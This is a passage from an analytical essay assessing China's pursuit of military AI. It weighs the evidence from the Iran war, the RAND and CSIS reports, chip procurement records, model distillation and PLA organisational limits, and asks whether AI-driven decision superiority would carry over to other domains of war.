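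The first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That is about as direct an attack on an enemy's ability to decide as possible, yet his son took over and Iran kept fighting. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by Newsweek, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

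Bombing often failed to produce political results before AI existed, and intelligence dominance is a theory about armies fighting each other, so the lack of political results in Iran is weak evidence against it. The opening strikes are also weak evidence in its favour, because the United States and Israel had far better aircraft and munitions than Iran and would probably have hit a great many targets without Maven. The war didn't test Maven against an enemy able to jam its networks, feed it false data, attack its data centres and run a comparable system of its own. China and the United States would each face such an enemy if they fought each other.

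The war is closer to what the Chinese scholar Huang Zhong predicted in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* (2019), a study of AI and international relations. Huang thought AI would not fundamentally change the military balance for the time being, but would make Western countries more willing to attack small and medium-sized ones. It is not known whether AI influenced the decision to attack Iran.

### Does the lead carry over?

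The Chinese argument is that a side that decides faster and better will also gain superiority in the air, at sea and everywhere else. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives a more complicated picture. It divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and attack against defence in cyberspace.

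Better AI might not be enough to defeat a larger force. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, an account of the report, describes a battle in which 950 cheap, simple drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The battle is based on a model from the First World War, apparently Lanchester's square law, which Jia and Wang also use. In this model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force with half as many drones as its enemy therefore needs drones four times as effective to match it.

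Russian authors cited by Puranen and Kukkola think AI might make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. If they are right, the square law implies that this would make up for being outnumbered by a little over two to one at the low end and almost four to one at the high end. That would be a huge advantage, but a rival with enough factories could overcome it. The law also assumes that every unit can find and shoot at the enemy's units, which depends on how well each side can hide its own units and find the other's.

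Defenders can reply that AI creates quantity as well as quality. Jia and Wang note that training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs between 3 and 11 million dollars, whereas an air force can copy a trained program into every drone it has. But it still has to build the drones. If both sides have all the AI they need, production may become the main constraint. PLA authors used similar reasoning to argue that information dominance was no longer enough, and it could apply to intelligence dominance too.

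Burdette and colleagues advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command (giving subordinates a goal and leaving the method to them) and cyber resilience. These depend on different strengths, so a country could be ahead in one and behind in another. Some would also help the side with worse AI. Decoys reduce what the better system can detect, and units used to working without constant orders can carry on when the enemy cuts their communications. RAND's framework is preliminary, but no single advantage in it seems likely to decide the contests in the other areas.

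Jia and Wang reach a similar conclusion from inside China. They accept that a much faster decision loop can make an opponent's forces collapse, but call AI an "enabler" (赋能器) of informatized warfare, not the start of a new form of war. Drone swarms can survive losses that would cripple a force built around a few expensive aircraft. But great powers will still need aircraft carriers and airfields to operate over long distances, and large ground radars because small drones can't carry enough power. Drones make all of these easier for an enemy to attack.

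Part of their case is now out of date. In 2020 they described AI as suited to tasks with clear rules and boundaries, such as board games, image recognition and translation, but current systems do far more. The argument from distance and energy has held up better because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

Russian military authors are also less inclined to see a new form of war. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian authors expect large military gains from AI, but mostly fit it into older ideas about information superiority and deterrence. They give it a supporting role in command, while Chinese authors are more likely to foresee humans and machines thinking together and armies reorganising around this. Both groups draw on Marxist military thought and watch the United States closely, so their disagreement suggests the Chinese conclusion doesn't simply follow from the technology.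 Puranen and Kukkola think China's position as a rising power may be part of the reason, since a new form of war would give it a chance to overtake the United States.

### Nuclear weapons

An army that controlled every other domain would still face its opponent's nuclear weapons. Jia and Wang argue that AI does little to change this. Software can only process signals that sensors pick up. Drones with conventional warheads can't destroy hardened silos, and are unlikely to find every mobile launcher hidden in the mountains or every missile submarine in the ocean. They are also too slow to intercept a ballistic missile after its boost phase. The losing side could therefore still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

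Jia and Wang also claim that AI makes war between great powers less likely, because each side will be better able to destroy the other's bases, radars and carriers, which should deter both. This is less convincing than their argument about nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works because enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. If airfields and carriers are easy to destroy, the side that shoots first may gain a great deal, which is the temptation Xu and Yang worried about. Jia and Wang suggest that future swarms might survive to strike back, but admit that this is a long-term possibility. They also concede that a country losing its conventional strength might rely more on nuclear threats.

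According to Puranen and Kukkola, Pang Hongliang expects great powers to fight limited wars mainly with robots, at sea or in deserts, where few people would die and escalation would be easier to manage. It is unclear why the loser of such a battle would give up anything important. It could still replace the machines it lost, send its remaining forces, or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

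## Could the Chinese military achieve it?

Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng's chain from data to weapons needs good data, the computing power to process it and better algorithms than the enemy's. It also needs officers who will act on the results and an organisation that lets them. Data and organisation look like bigger problems than chips, which are the subject of most news coverage of China's military AI.

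### What Chinese experts worried about

For the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched a large Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon" or "deterrence", and read the 130 relevant ones. He concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12.

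The authors saw problems at almost every step from sensor to weapon. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others thought Chinese sensors were worse than the best foreign ones, especially under water, and that data links were too slow and too easy to jam. Different parts of the force were developing systems without common standards, so these might not work together, and testing was weak. Many authors also distrusted AI because they couldn't explain its decisions and an enemy could fool it with misleading inputs.

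Most of the authors believed that the United States was ahead in military AI. Bresnick concluded that the obstacles could hold back the PLA's modernization in the short to medium term, although the US military seemed to face many of the same ones.

The study measures worries rather than capabilities. Authors outside secret programmes may not know what the PLA has, and those inside can't write about it. Because criticizing the PLA openly can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations to improve something as evidence that it was deficient. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it probably overstates the problems somewhat, since researchers everywhere recommend more work in their own field.

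Some of the complaints are now out of date, though the ones about data are less so. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT and describe much weaker AI than exists today. The PLA has also reorganised, creating an Information Support Force in April 2024 to build and run its networks and giving it its own engineering university a year later.

### Data from an army that hasn't fought

In March 2026 RAND published an update, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, in which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals and the official press, dated January 2024 to July 2025. They could read only the abstracts of some journal articles. Most of the research aimed to improve the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers were working on software to identify enemy radars, track ships and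 guess the purpose of an approaching drone. Two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command proposed assigning strikes the way a delivery company assigns orders. Commanders would post a live list of targets, and software would match each one with a suitable weapon.

These researchers still lacked data from real operations, particularly for underwater detection and complex air combat. They proposed standardizing measurements, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that learn from small samples. Artificial data could help a program pick out a submarine against background noise if the simulated physics is accurate. It would be less useful for preparing the program to face a real enemy, and Li and Zhao's simulated contests have the same weakness.

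Wang and colleagues think AI is already well suited to finding and identifying targets, but that decisions in confused fighting may require a better understanding of the world than the models of late 2025 had. Models have improved a lot since then, but better reasoning would not supply the missing combat records.

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines what this inexperience might mean for the PLA. The November report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on published sources and interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have dealt directly with Chinese forces. Its title is a Chinese expression that PLA Daily has used repeatedly since 2018, according to *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋* (吳, 2026).

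Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have trouble getting its services to fight together, despite a decade of reforms and new joint commands. They also doubt that it can find, strike and assess targets it hasn't planned for. Ma (2026) writes in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* that, according to the report, observers thought the air force was far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. Exercises don't fully make up for the lack of combat experience, because they are often scripted or too easy.

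Li and Zhao want AI for tasks like finding and hitting a moving ship, so this weakness is also a reason for the PLA to adopt it. But Jones and colleagues also report falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. A program that learned from such records would overestimate how well Chinese units shoot and how many of their vehicles work, even if it had more computing power.

The CSIS report deliberately looks for weaknesses because, it says, other studies concentrate on the PLA's strengths, so it is not a balanced estimate of who would win a war. It also acknowledges that American forces have no recent experience against a major power. Their combat data from Iraq and Iran may be a poor guide to a war with China.

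The PLA can also learn from other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts identify new methods in the drone war in Ukraine and how the PLA turns them into training, purchases and changes to its forces. This gives the PLA tactics and ideas, but not combat data from its own sensors and weapons.

### Chips

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* identified at least seven universities with military ties that had sought access to the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell in China. They included Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, both on a US trade blacklist. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether any of the seven had obtained the chips and found no evidence that they had broken export rules.

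Later records settled the question for one of them, Northwestern Polytechnical. It bought two Nvidia H200s in October for its management school, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Its cybersecurity school had also signed two contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each, for adapting and training AI models.

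C4ADS (2026), an American research group, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, a tiny number for AI research. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes an analysis of more than 3,800 PLA tenders from 2019 to 2025, in which military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times. Almost half of the requests were for two restricted Nvidia models, the A100 and A800, but the tenders don't show whether the military received the chips.

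Nvidia says China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". The company wants to sell in China, so it has a reason to play down the danger, but the small orders are consistent with its claim. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* says they suggest that the military relies at least partly on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* reports that Beijing is pushing for self-sufficiency and has limited imports of the H200 to a few important AI developers.

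A few good chips can still be useful. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that an eight-chip server is far too small to train a leading model, but is enough to adapt an existing Chinese one for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. The PLA can therefore leave the most expensive training to companies. The procurement records don't show what it would need to run such models across a whole theatre of war.

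### Models and distillation

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. China is therefore behind by the standard of Li Minghai's "algorithm game", in which the better algorithms win. But many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the PLA can adapt them on its own computers, cut off from the internet.

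A delay of a few months may not matter much to an army whose bureaucracy takes three years to put new software into service. Open models have a drawback in war, since the enemy can download them too and search for inputs that mislead them. Some of those inputs might still work against the military version.

How China stays so close is disputed. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The method is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

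In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November report by Reuters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, China's position is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because American companies could try to block distillation. Distillation is also better suited to catching up with a stronger model than to overtaking it, and intelligence dominance requires a lead.

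### Party control

PLA forces have a political commissar alongside the military commander. Communist Party leaders consider this a strength because it reinforces their control. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement in combat and slow the response to unexpected events. Xi's purges of senior officers, which have reached the Central Military Commission, may have made these problems worse. According to Ma's summary of the report, the purges have left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on decisions from the centre, in a culture where one mistake can end a career. Even if software proposed a strike within seconds, these officers might wait for someone more senior to approve it.

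The same weaknesses could make AI more attractive to the leadership. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces and deal with surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA might use advanced AI to make up for such shortcomings. A system that showed senior leaders every unit and drafted orders would also let them rely less on the judgement, and perhaps the loyalty, of the officers below them.

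Analysts disagree about how much the Party's priorities harm the PLA as a fighting force. Heath (2025) argues in *The Chinese Military’s Doubtful Combat Readiness* that the PLA remains focused on keeping the Party in power rather than on preparing for war. Tirk (2026) takes the opposite position in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. The two aims needn't conflict in peacetime, when a commissar does little to slow the PLA down.

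How useful AI is to the Chinese military depends heavily on whether its network survives. Centralized command could work well while Beijing can see the battle and reach its units. Jones and colleagues therefore advise the United States to attack Chinese military networks and use the confusion to set commanders against commissars. Units that lost contact would need the initiative that centralization discourages. The "micro decision centres" that Sheng Fei and colleagues proposed in PLA Daily might help. The Party could approve their rules beforehand and let them act alone, but it would have to trust software with freedom that it hesitates to give its officers.

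### The case for overtaking

Chinese strategists reasonably argue that AI is their best chance to catch up, because a change in technology can reduce the value of an opponent's lead in older weapons. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a racing driver might pass a rival on a bend. Fu Wanjuan of the National University of Defense Technology hopes AI will open a new "generational gap" between the PLA and the armed forces of developed countries, this time in China's favour.

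The PLA also has fewer old systems to replace, so it can design new equipment around modern networks instead of adding them later. Many American ships and aircraft are decades old, and Ma notes that the programmes to replace them are late and over budget. China is the world's largest shipbuilder, and its navy has more than 400 ships, about a third more than the American fleet. But some of the writers Bresnick studied complained that parts of the PLA still depended on old and fragile data links.

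China also tries to make civilian technology serve the military, a policy known as civil-military fusion. It has large industries in cheap drones, self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to borrow from automated factories and warehouses to move supplies faster and with fewer people. Self-driving vehicles could carry ammunition to the front. China's drone factories would matter even more if AI makes quantity more important than quality, as Burdette and colleagues think it might.

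The PLA's record supports some of this optimism. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart 2026) describes years of work on modifying civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, hardening dozens of air bases and expanding missile forces. The Pentagon's December 2025 report, discussed in *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson 2026), found that China was still progressing towards its 2027 goals despite the purges. These projects don't depend on AI, but they show that the PLA can carry out long and difficult plans under Party control.

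The argument for overtaking is strongest where AI can replace something the PLA lacks. Robots might one day make up for its shortage of professional maintenance staff, for example, although PLA logistics researchers say that power supply, movement and unreliable algorithms are still obstacles. The argument is weaker where AI depends on what the PLA lacks. Software that combines data from ships, aircraft and satellites needs working links between them and records in compatible formats. The PLA can't skip that work, because its own plan treats intelligentization as building on mechanization and information networks.

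### Demonstrations and working systems

China displayed uncrewed weapons at its military parade on 3 September 2025, and official media praised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. People's Daily's examples also included simulations used to rehearse the parade and AI that tracked the equipment. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing a swarm in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. The drones could fly in formation and divide up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets, but Wang and colleagues still describe swarms as a technology under development.

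Their review found much better evidence of everyday use in supply and training than in combat decisions.

| Use of AI | Public evidence | Apparent stage |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses and supplies | Reports from local army, navy and air force units | In use |
| Education and simulated training | Numerous articles and news stories | In use |
| Uncrewed weapons | Parade in September 2025 | Built; combat performance unknown |
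| Drone swarms | Television report on tests in January 2026 | Testing |
| Faster decision loops | Conceptual discussions in PLA publications | No public evidence of use |

The last row matters most for intelligence dominance, and Wang and colleagues found no concrete application or published result there. The PLA may have working systems that it keeps secret, since Chinese media cover logistics in far more detail than weapons or tactics. An unscripted exercise against a capable opponent would be a better test than a parade, but the PLA would have little reason to publish the results.
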